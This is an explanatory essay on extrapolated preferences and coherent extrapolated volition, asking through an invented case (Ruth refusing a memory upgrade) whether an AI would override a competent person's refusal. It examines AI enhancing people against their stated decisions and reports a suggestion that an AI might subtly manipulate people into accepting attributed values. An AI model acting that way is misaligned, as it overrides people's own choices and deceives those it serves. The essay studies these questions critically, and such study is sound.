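# Present refusals of human enhancement and extrapolated preferences for it

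## What is an extrapolated preference, and how can it conflict with a refusal?

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want if their knowledge, reasoning or character were improved in a specified way. Philosophers have long used such preferences to say what is good for someone whose actual wants rest on mistakes. Since 2004, some AI researchers have also proposed them as an alignment target, the goal or rule that an AI system would follow if it were successfully aligned. These proposals are meant for a superintelligence, a machine much smarter than the smartest human, which could do exactly what people ask and still produce something nobody wanted.

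The proposal becomes uncomfortable when someone refuses something that her improved self would accept. Human enhancement is a clear case. Enhancement means a change to a person's body or mind that raises a capacity above what is usual or healthy for a human being. A drug that gives a healthy adult perfect recall counts as enhancement, but one that restores a failing memory does not. A refusal is a competent person's present, expressed decision not to undergo enhancement. An override occurs when a machine enhances her despite her refusal, on the ground that her improved self would want it.

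### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the basic idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but he still wants box B in a sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition". Yudkowsky argues that a friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has not really helped him.

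He offers four ways to state what went wrong. First, Fred is disappointed with A and would have been happier with B. Second, Fred will look back and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would be satisfied if he had chosen it. Third, Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Fourth, Fred would have picked B if he had known one simple fact. All four hold for Fred, so it doesn't matter which is most important. In other cases, only some of them hold.

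The hypothetical Fred who knows where the diamond is can serve as a simple example of an idealized self. The idealization procedure gives Fred one fact and changes nothing else about him. This change is so slight that most people would not notice they had used a procedure.

Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks him what the code of a friendly AI should look like, which is a much harder question. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of education, would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. Fred's possible future selves would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those selves. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. "Fred wants this code" is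 a much stronger claim than "Fred wants box B", even though the two look like the same kind of statement.

### From a theory of a person's good to an instruction for a machine

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, finds a forerunner of extrapolated preference in John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two things is the one that people fully acquainted with both prefer. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered a similar view, that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and others later developed their own versions. Sobel calls the common form a full-information account. In such an account, what is good for a person is determined by what she would prefer if she had accurate information about the world and about what each option would be like.

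Peter Railton, who acknowledges a debt to Brandt's work on rational desire, added an important detail in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Asking what A+ wants for himself would be a mistake, because his needs differ from A's. For instance, A+ has no use for more information, since he already has it all.

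Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it. Milk would upset his stomach further, while clear fluids would soon make him feel better, though he finds the thought of them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows all this, including the distaste, and would want Lonnie to want the fluids. On Railton's account, the fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, and facts about his body and circumstances make them so. Philosophers still dispute the account, including Zhuang in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

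AI researchers came to the idea through a different problem: they needed to give a powerful machine instructions, and the obvious ones looked dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's current desires. The easiest way to do this might be to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground. Making today's moral opinions permanent is also risky. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence and asking for, among other things, glorious deaths in battle. A machine that acted on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer might avoid both outcomes.

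The best-known attempt is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a superintelligence would act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated preferences agree on. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a self-directed superintelligence, provided its builders trust their ability to align it. CEV belongs to a wider family of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Bostrom's reason for it in *Superintelligence* (2014) is that "we may not know what we truly want" or what is in our interest.

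AI companies now write rules for their commercial models that consider both what people decide now and what they would decide on reflection. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directs the company's models to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and warns them against assuming too much about what she "really" wants. It also accepts reliance on the model when the person "would endorse" it on reflection. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* called for models that understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the values is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant editing someone's code can usually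 respect both the present decision and the reflective one, but this is harder when the two conflict and the decision affects the person's own mind.

### Ruth declines an upgrade

In an invented case, an AI system offers Ruth, a competent adult, a safe upgrade to her memory and reasoning. She declines and gives three reasons. She mistakenly believes the procedure would destroy her old memories. She values living within ordinary human limits. She also thinks a change this large would remake her desires, and she doesn't want that. The system predicts that Ruth's idealized self would accept.

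Of Ruth's reasons for refusing the upgrade, only her belief about her memories resembles Fred's mistake. Fred asked for box A to get the diamond, and Ruth is refusing the upgrade partly to keep her memories. Both have chosen the wrong means to something they already want. If someone shows Ruth that her memories would survive, she loses this reason to refuse without having to change anything she cares about.

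In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky described a procedure that handles this kind of error well. The essay's example is a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI with an accurate model of this person will predict that he drinks the bleach. But if the AI can separate his basic values from his beliefs about the world, it can replace his beliefs with its own, leave the values alone and run the model again. The model's output is then a request for water.

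The same operation removes Ruth's false belief about her memories, but it does not obviously affect her other reasons for refusing. If the system still predicts that she would accept, its idealization procedure has probably done more than correct her factual errors.

Her attachment to ordinary human limits may rest on a factual mistake. Perhaps she assumes that enhanced people grow bored, which someone could check. But if she values a life within those limits for its own sake, she isn't mistaken about which choice gives her what she wants. She could learn more about enhancement and still decline it.

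Arbital's account of extrapolation also includes improvements other than knowledge. One is hearing more arguments. A person who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another is self-knowledge. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, might stop after seeing how much of the motive was bitterness toward the people who wear them. Ruth's attachment to human limits could turn out to be fear of surgery, or it could be exactly what she says it is. Anyone who says that her idealized self would accept enhancement therefore needs to explain which improvement changed her answer.

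Yudkowsky's four descriptions of Fred's mistake also no longer give the same answer in Ruth's case. She might well be happier with the upgrade. Her view in retrospect does not help much, since she may never regret refusing the upgrade but may also be delighted if she accepts it. It is hard to say that she "really" wanted it all along in the way Fred wanted the box with the diamond. The remaining test, what she would choose if she knew more, gives an answer only after someone has decided how much besides her knowledge may change.

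Ruth's objection to having her wants remade is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences and how they may change. Fred has no such preference, and he loses nothing he values when he learns where the diamond is. Muehlhauser and Helm take Ruth's worry seriously on a larger scale, quoting the philosopher David Chalmers on the need to avoid an AI that fulfills people's values by changing those values. If an enhanced Ruth reports that she is glad of the upgrade, that doesn't answer the worry, because the original Ruth would expect her to be glad if the worry were justified.

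### What an AI could do with the prediction

Even a correct prediction does not determine what the system should do, just as the location of the diamond did not determine what Fred's friend should do. Yudkowsky lists several options. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand over B regardless, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make the mistake and learn from it.

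Moving the diamond is an attractive solution for Fred because he gets both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted. Ruth's case has no equivalent because she refuses the upgrade itself, which leaves four possible responses.

- **Enhance her anyway.** This is the override. The system acts on what the idealized Ruth would want and sets aside what the actual Ruth has said.
- **Argue with her.** The system takes the prediction as a sign that there are facts or arguments that could move her, and presents them. Telling her that her memories would survive is a mild example. A sustained effort to talk her out of valuing ordinary human life is a much stronger one.
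- **Offer and wait.** The system makes sure she knows that the upgrade exists and remains available, and does nothing more unless she asks.
- **Leave her alone.** The system treats the matter as closed and does not raise it again.

Waiting, arguing with Ruth, and overriding her refusal are all compatible with believing that her idealized self would accept, but they rely on that prediction to different degrees. Waiting requires only that the prediction might be right. Arguing requires somewhat more, since there should be something worth telling her. Overriding her refusal requires that the prediction be right and that it entitle someone to act against her stated decision.

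The philosophical theories do not establish that entitlement. On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie, but it does not follow that a bystander may force him to drink them. Sobel defends the view that an idealized person's desires "ground" her good, meaning that they make things good for her, against the rival view that they merely track a good that exists independently. Even if Sobel is right and Ruth's idealized desires make the upgrade good for her, that does not settle who decides whether she gets it.

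The essay that crazy88 co-wrote makes a related distinction between ideal-advisor theories, which try to define what is of value to a person, and the extrapolation of one person's volition, which is a technique for finding it out. Such a technique produces evidence about Ruth's interests, which can be strong or weak and must be weighed against other evidence. That includes her refusal, since she knows a good deal about her own life. Railton himself warns that giving a person the information and powers needed to idealize her may disturb the psychology under study. The evidence can also be shared with the person it concerns. In Arbital's example, a trustworthy AI tells someone that, after some thought, she would not want to eat cows. She learns something from this and still decides what to eat.

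Treating the prediction as authority is a different practice. Ruth's refusal becomes one more input to the extrapolation, and she has no further say once the system has computed the output. Ruth has actually refused, and even a perfect forecast that she would agree under certain conditions gives the system only hypothetical consent, which is consent a person would give under stated conditions but has not given.

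Yudkowsky holds that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." His reasons are that people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their supposed good. Both are failings of the helper, and he adds that different precautions apply to a genie, his stand-in for a powerful machine. A superintelligence might predict Ruth almost perfectly and have no urge to meddle. If her refusal should still stop it, the reason must be something other than the risk of misjudging her.

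## Would coherent extrapolated volition, as written, override a refusal?

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives a superintelligence several reasons to hesitate before enhancing Ruth, but it neither forbids enhancing her nor instructs the superintelligence to override her refusal. The outcome depends on what an extrapolated humanity would decide, and on how far some of Yudkowsky's cautious rules still apply, since he proposes them in one part of the paper and downgrades them in another.

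### Adding knowledge and adding neurons

CEV is what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. When Fred asked for the wrong box, he needed to know more. Yudkowsky also considers a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to hear that the diamond is in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and who would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled, which in CEV is a reason to give it less weight.

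The first example of "thought faster" is just as modest. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think, she would find and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky then extends the phrase, "arbitrarily" by his own account, to thinking smarter, including whatever a mind could do with more computing power or more neurons. Ruth could think for another week without anyone's help, but extra neurons are close to what she turned down.

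The system makes these changes to a model of Ruth, not to her brain. The model approximates an ideal that Yudkowsky describes as reaching into a person's mind, inserting new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what opinion she holds after fifty years of growing up. This extrapolation overrides nobody unless the system acts on the result.

Some recent writers describe a process that gives the person more choice. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (habryka, 2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a person who "could choose to make himself smarter and wiser". A simulated Ruth with that choice might decline the first upgrade, and her extrapolated wishes would then stay close to her present ones. The 2004 description of the upgrades doesn't include this choice, although CEV does take into account how people would wish to be extrapolated.

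### Where Ruth's reasons fall on the scale

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. If a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow that down, her extrapolated volition has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if she got it and would complain indignantly if she didn't. Distance runs from the actual decision, which Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", through three further marks:

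- **Short distance:** the person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish if someone explained it.
- **Medium distance:** she would need extended education and argument, after which the wish would seem massively obvious in retrospect.
- **Long distance:** her present self finds the wish blankly incomprehensible.

Ruth's refusal is the starting point for extrapolation. Correcting her false belief about her memories requires extrapolating only a short distance. If that belief were her only reason for refusing, "Ruth wants the upgrade" would be nearly as safe a claim as "Fred wants box B".

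Ruth's attachment to ordinary human limits is harder to place on Yudkowsky's scale. It could lie at medium distance if it rests on assumptions that a long education would undo. If she values those limits for their own sake and no argument would move her, her position doesn't fit anywhere on the scale. Long distance doesn't fit because Yudkowsky reserves it for wishes that the present self cannot comprehend, not ones it merely finds outrageous, and Ruth understands the wish to be smarter even though she doesn't share it.

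Ruth's remaining objection is to having her desires remade. A much more intelligent Ruth might want things that today's Ruth could not understand, so her approval of the upgrade would be a long-distance extrapolation. But Yudkowsky suspects that if self-modification were routine, people would treat predictable regret about it much like Fred's regret about the boxes, as a short-distance extrapolation. The distance between Ruth and her enhanced self could therefore shrink on his scale because her neighbors had grown used to upgrades, even if Ruth herself had not changed.

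These placements matter because distance, spread and muddle all reduce an extrapolated wish's influence on what the system does. Muddle also weakens opposition, so the system may discount Ruth's refusal if it treats her three reasons as one mix of error, principle and fear. If it examines each reason separately, it should find that one goes away and the other two are quite consistent.

### What would hold the system back

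A forecast that an idealized Ruth would accept the upgrade does not settle whether CEV would override her refusal. In a June 2004 mailing-list reply, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that the question is what extrapolated humankind would decide, and that what it would want is only a special case. An idealized Ruth could want the upgrade for herself and still decide that nobody should impose it on a person who has refused it.

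CEV also requires coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Blocking agreement should be easier than creating it. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page about the proposal, Yudkowsky adds that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolation. Where the extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them. If Ruth accepts the upgrade in half of her plausible futures and refuses it in the other half, the AI has a reason to leave the offer standing and do nothing more.

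When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI implementing coherent extrapolated volition should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky also suggests that CEV should choose a small set of universal background rules rather than try to perfect every detail of individual lives. By "rules" he means something like laws of nature, which people can learn and plan around. One current rule, he says, is that people age, slowly lose neurons and die, which is the opposite of what he would prefer. A system confined to such rules would have no reason to single Ruth out for an upgrade, but it could still change the conditions everybody lives under. If a new rule stopped human brains from declining with age, Ruth's would stop declining too, and she might reasonably regard that as the loss of a limit she valued.

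He also expects fairly little of the system. He guesses that people would want CEV to give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide their own futures. For that purpose, the AI needs a forecast about a population, which may be much more reliable than a forecast about one person. In his example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Such a forecast might support making safe upgrades available to everyone, but it would be of very little use in deciding whether Ruth should have one.

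### Where the protection gives way

Yudkowsky's rule that an informed refusal settles the matter would protect Ruth, but he states it only for humans dealing with humans. For powerful machines, he describes a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders the genie to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

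The example supports letting a genie withhold something deadly from a person who demands it. Ruth demands nothing and has asked the genie to stay away, so enhancing her would impose a benefit on her. One can accept the case against the obedient genie without accepting this imposition. However, Yudkowsky doesn't draw this distinction, and he gives genies no precaution that would serve the same purpose as the human rule.

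The cautious rules about agreement and influence are less firm than they first appear. Yudkowsky separates the "initial dynamic", the extrapolation procedure that programmers write and run, from the world people might eventually choose to live in. The initial dynamic may rewrite or replace itself if extrapolated humanity decides it should. He calls rules for a pleasant world "auxiliary dynamics" and argues for leaving them out of the initial version because they add complexity, are guesses, and would be harder to remove than to add later. From the start, he counts the preference for background rules as an auxiliary dynamic.

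A few paragraphs later, he moves the rules about coherence and influence there too. He worries that if every change needed broad agreement, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, so a sufficiently strong majority should perhaps be able to rewrite the procedure outright. The initial dynamic might still include the rules, but only if they do not block such a rewrite. For Ruth, this means that the instruction to be slow about acting on people may be absent when the system starts. Yudkowsky expects a decent procedure to rediscover good auxiliary rules, but he is predicting what extrapolated humanity would choose, which guarantees her nothing. He left the reversal visible in the paper to show that he was still working the issues out, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

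A present decision counts for something in the extrapolation. But Yudkowsky writes that if a person's future self "would predictably shriek in horror", the future self may override the decision despite the added distance. He does not state how much weight a present decision has, or how much horror would outweigh it.

He also does not treat present-day shock as proof that a future has gone wrong. He argues that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including changes that were improvements. His deliberately shocking list of things that might happen in a good future includes everyone being uploaded "whether they like it or not". Uploading means running a person's mind on a computer in place of a brain. He neither predicts nor recommends forced uploading, but he does not rule it out. He reports that he once opposed even the smallest nonconsensual change to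 a person and is no longer sure. He declines to write individual rights into the initial dynamic, and the human checker he considers, a "Last Judge", could only let the whole system proceed or stop it.

One of his speculations comes closer to compulsory enhancement. Humankind might define a range of satisfactory states of mind and require any mind outside that range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next. Ruth, a competent adult, would meet today's standard, but a far more intelligent extrapolated humanity could set a higher one, and the initial dynamic would not prevent that.

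### Steering Ruth or sparing her regret

If the cautious rules do survive, the most promising one for Ruth is that the system should be more reluctant to make specific things happen than to prevent them. Yudkowsky illustrates it with distant future selves who have an 80% probability of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Distance and spread should weaken the case for making something happen much faster than the case for preventing something.

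Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the numbers here are invented to show the structure. Each step of distance multiplies the force of a "do this" by 0.5 and the force of a "don't do that" by 0.9. The system acts when the force exceeds 0.5. The cheesecake is three steps away, Ruth's idealized self is two steps away, and both predictions have a probability of 80%.

| Case | Description of the act | Force | Does the system act? |
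|---|---|---|---|
| Cheesecake | Fill people's lives with it | 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.10 | No |
| Cheesecake | Stop people destroying it | 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58 | Yes |
| Ruth | Give her the upgrade | 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20 | No |
| Ruth | Prevent an unenhanced life that she would regret | 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65 | Yes |

Baking cheesecakes and guarding them are different activities, so the system can use the asymmetry to choose between them. In Ruth's case, the same upgrade fits both descriptions, and the verdict depends on the baseline. If the baseline is her present condition, the upgrade steers her somewhere new, but if it is the life her idealized self would choose, leaving her unenhanced is the harm and the upgrade prevents it.

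The cheesecake example favors Ruth, since Yudkowsky wants to protect the cheesecakes that already exist. By analogy, her unenhanced mind should be preserved. But he does not treat the present as a safe baseline in general. He argues that CEV should look ahead for common practices that people will come to see as crimes against humanity, and his candidates include "not knowing the basic laws of physics", a lack of knowledge that nobody is imposing on people. If missing knowledge can be a horror that the system should prevent, missing intelligence might be one too.

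He does offer another way to tell the cases apart. The system needs less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to direct people into one. Suppose that soon after the upgrade appears, Ruth remains unenhanced in 90 of 100 plausible futures. Enhancing her then means pushing her into the remaining 10, which requires a lot of agreement. Decades later, when nearly everyone she knows has taken the upgrade and the pressure to join them has grown, she may remain unenhanced in only 10 of 100. Overriding her refusal then rules out only those 10, which requires less agreement. Under this test, the same refusal becomes easier to override as fewer other people refuse.

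The answer also depends on who would feel the regret. If Ruth lives an ordinary life and is content with it, only a hypothetical, upgraded Ruth would be horrified by her choice. Yudkowsky wants future selves to be able to warn "You're going to predictably regret that!", which most naturally refers to regret felt by someone who will actually exist. On this narrower reading, the system could not justify an upgrade by pointing to regret that only an upgraded Ruth would feel. This reading might even help her, because a future Ruth could be appalled to learn that someone had changed her mind by force. But Yudkowsky also gives a voice to future selves too remote for people today to comprehend, and he does not require that the person being protected ever become one.

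The numbers in the table also leave out Ruth's own "no". Yudkowsky tells the system to heed warnings from extrapolated selves, while her refusal counts for something as a present decision. If it subtracts 0.3 from the force of preventing her regret, the result is 0.35 and the system leaves her alone, but if it subtracts 0.1, the result is 0.55 and the system enhances her. The paper has no rule that counts every change to a person's mind as a "do this", whatever the change is meant to prevent. Such a rule would remove much of the ambiguity.

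### Pizza toppings and the later version

Arbital's later account of CEV drops the 2004 measures of distance, spread and muddle, along with the yes/no asymmetry. It also idealizes people further. In it, they know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly. The idealized Ruth would be very different from the woman who declined the upgrade, and the later account lacks the 2004 measures of that difference.

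On the other hand, the later account is clearer about leaving people alone where they differ. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. Enhancement might be like a topping, with some extrapolated people wanting it and others not. But the AI leaves toppings alone because people's wishes about them vary, and the example gives no separate protection to choices that concern only the person who makes them. If nearly everyone's extrapolated self wanted everyone enhanced, the example would not protect Ruth's refusal.

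Another pizza example, from Arbital, gives Ruth's refusal more support. Arbital considers how to help someone with circular preferences among toppings, and suggests letting him choose his own pizza while making sure it isn't poisonous. It lists giving him pepperoni because he would like the taste best, even though he is a vegetarian, as an unhelpful response. Ruth resembles the vegetarian because she might well like the upgrade once she had it, but has a principle against it. Arbital treats the vegetarian's principle as a limit on what counts as help, but leaves open what would follow if his idealized self ate meat.

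The later account would also delay any override, because it describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at machine intelligence. It recommends starting with a "Task AGI", which carries out limited tasks that people set for it. Such a machine would have no general mission to improve Ruth's life, so it would enhance her only if someone ordered it to. In a signed addition from 2023, Yudkowsky goes further, writing that trying to implement CEV probably wasn't a good idea for humans of ordinary intelligence, even with a long time to deliberate. LessWrong lists the Arbital text as last edited on August 19, 2023.

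In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay published in November, Zhou (2026) thanks Yudkowsky for weeks of argument about AI but rejects the premise of CEV. Zhou holds that each person is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition to hand over to a machine. The essay gives only Zhou's side and does not show whether Yudkowsky has changed his mind about the proposal.

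Zhou also wants it on record that "I do not consent". His refusal is broader than Ruth's refusal of one upgrade, because he declines to let any machine take charge of human minds or of humanity's future. The 2004 paper includes a provision for objections on that scale. If people's extrapolated selves do not want the system to act on their volitions, it replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down. But that refusal has to come from the extrapolated selves, and Zhou objects to letting them speak for him.

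## Does the wish to be a certain kind of person protect a refusal?

Two clauses in Yudkowsky's definition of CEV give the actual person some say over her extrapolated self. The first bases CEV on what we would wish if we "were more the people we wished we were". The second requires the extrapolation to run "as we wish that extrapolated". Ruth doesn't want her desires remade, so both clauses seem to support her refusal. Whether they protect it depends on which Ruth the system asks, and when.

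### Fred wants to kill Steve

Yudkowsky explains the first clause with the example of Fred, who has decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and has invented this reason to justify himself. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.

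The AI then extrapolates Fred's growth over the years and finds that his wish to be free of hatred gets stronger, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. When it turns down the hatred in its model of Fred, the resulting Fred is horrified that he ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and he rates this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He adds that he would not murder Steve for Fred in any case, and that he uses the example only to ask whether doing so would count as helping Fred.

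Yudkowsky considers a simpler design that extrapolates people's compassion and leaves out their hatred. He prefers to have the system find the judgment that hatred is bad in people themselves, so that the programmers never have to make it. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" makes this a general rule that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and parts of her personality that she would want it to. The system therefore leaves out Fred's hatred because he would want it left out.

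### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt named attitudes like Fred's in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, according to the definition quoted on a Pomona College course page. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a person who wants to want to concentrate on her work. They also describe Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug, wants not to take it, and wants to be moved by the desire to abstain.

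Ruth's attachment to ordinary human limits is a first-order preference because it concerns how she lives. Her objection to having her desires remade is a second-order preference, or meta-preference. Unlike Fred and the addict, who are each at odds with one of their own desires, Ruth wants to keep the desires she has now. A system that drops only the desires she would disown therefore has no reason to drop her attachment to ordinary limits.

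Ruth objects to a change in her actual brain, but the extrapolation upgrades only a model of her. She might not mind the simulation, just as she might be curious about what a stranger would advise. The clause about how people wish to be extrapolated helps her only if she also objects to letting a remade Ruth decide for her. That is a separate objection, though many people with her worry would probably say they share it.

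### Asking Ruth before or after the upgrade

Suppose Ruth does have this further wish, and the system plans three changes to its model of her. It will correct her belief about her memories, give her a year to think, and add neurons until she is far more intelligent than any living person.

In one version, the system asks the present Ruth about each change before making it. She accepts the correction and the year of thought but refuses the neurons, because she expects them to give the model different desires. The system makes only the changes she accepted. The extrapolated Ruth knows that her memories would survive and has thought hard about everything else. She could have changed her mind during that year, but if she values an ordinary life for its own sake, she probably still declines the upgrade.

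In the other version, the system makes all three changes and then asks. Ruth might notice that growing up, learning to read and falling in love all remade her desires, and that she never minded. She decides her old worry was a prejudice against unfamiliar changes. When the system asks whether her volition should include her attachment to ordinary limits, she says no, and the system predicts she would accept the upgrade. The system never treated her objection to having her desires remade as a reason against the change that removed it.

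A more intelligent Ruth could also keep the objection, or find a better argument for it. But Ruth's refusal would then depend on the judgment of a mind she had asked the system not to consult.

Fred's case doesn't show which version Yudkowsky has in mind, because Fred wishes he were free of hatred both now and in later years. The system gets the same answer whether it uses his present wish or his later one.

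### What the 2004 paper settles about the order

In Yudkowsky's account, the system checks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it works out what kind of friendly AI he would want once his volition is extrapolated. It is unclear whether today's Fred or a Fred who already knows more decides which desires to include. Yudkowsky's warning that people may want things they "wouldn't want to want" if they knew more and thought faster suggests the better-informed Fred.

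His answer to a question about wisdom supports the same conclusion. The system can ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting people the same question, and repeat this until the answers settle. It cannot ask how people would define wisdom if they were wiser, because it would already need a definition to find the wiser people. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self". It therefore starts from the present Ruth, but nobody asks her to approve the first step, which may already include extra neurons.

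The order of evaluation might even vary. If humanity's extrapolated wishes do not cohere, Yudkowsky would accept a rule requiring the system to try one other order before giving up. He doesn't say what the two orders are. If they resemble the two versions of Ruth's case, then whether her objection counts could depend on which order makes the extrapolated wishes of billions of other people cohere.

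He was also "still pondering" a related circular problem. CEV looks ahead to what people will value, but its own actions help shape that future. If it enhanced people, it would be consulting future selves it had helped create. The 2004 text leans toward improving Ruth before asking her, but does not rule out asking her first.

### Asking Ruth on a good day

The philosopher Connie Rosati gives a reason for asking the actual person first. In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), she defends internalism, roughly the view that nothing can be good for someone who isn't capable of caring about it. Many versions depend on what the person would care about under improved conditions. But people might care about almost anything under some conditions, such as hypnosis, so defenders of these versions have to explain why the conditions they choose should matter to the person herself.

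Under Rosati's solution, two-tier internalism, something can be good for a person only if she would want it for her actual self under the idealized conditions. She would also have to care about what she would want under those conditions when she is in "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning roughly that she is awake, calm and thinking clearly. In its review of an earlier Rosati article against full-information accounts, the Brown Electronic Article Review Service describes ordinary optimal conditions as freedom from emotional distress and awareness of the available information.

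To apply this to Ruth, someone would find her on a good day, tell her that her memories would survive, and ask whether she cares what a Ruth with many more neurons would want for her. If she doesn't, the upgraded Ruth's approval cannot show that the upgrade is good for her. The upgrade might still be good for her by another idealization that she does accept.

Rosati's test therefore supports consulting the present Ruth first, after correcting errors that anyone could correct. But like Railton's account, it concerns what is good for Ruth, not who may act on the answer. Philosophers also dispute whether any of Rosati's five arguments for internalism succeeds.

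### Giving the wish a weight

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong treats meta-preferences as part of the evidence about what someone wants. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's preferences using assumptions its designers supply. The aim is to produce a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, for one person at roughly one moment.

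Armstrong looks for preferences in a person's mental models, including those that a brief hypothetical question would bring out. He keeps the questions brief because a long one could create the preference it was meant to reveal. For the same reason, he is wary of a person's wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing. He removes preferences that rest on factual errors but does not try to make the person wise or good, so a selfish person's utility function will be selfish.

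Ruth would lose her false belief about her memories and keep her other reasons at their present strength. In Armstrong's scheme, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, but they don't automatically override them. A vague desire to meet some formal standard of behavior need not override a strong love for a particular person. So the more strongly Ruth holds her objection, the more it would protect her refusal.

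Armstrong gives separate treatment to identity preferences, which concern the kind of person someone wants to be. He thinks they may be more fragile than preferences about the world, and suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score, in place of a sum. Suppose Ruth wants to be someone who understands the world deeply and someone who keeps her present loves and loyalties. These scores are invented:

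| Option | Understanding | Loves and loyalties | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the upgrade | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Decline it | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Taking the sum favors the upgrade, but taking the minimum favors declining it, because great understanding then cannot make up for losing most of what she loves. Armstrong offers the idea tentatively and thinks a person's own trade-offs should ultimately decide how her preferences combine.

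The method is at an early stage. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and working through the example suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Armstrong also has no settled answer for people who reject whatever values a machine attributes to them, just because a machine did it. He expects their other preferences to stop an AI from forcibly rewriting them. But he suggests that if the result seemed safe enough, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Ruth would have good reason to object to that too.

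### A Ruth who wishes she were braver

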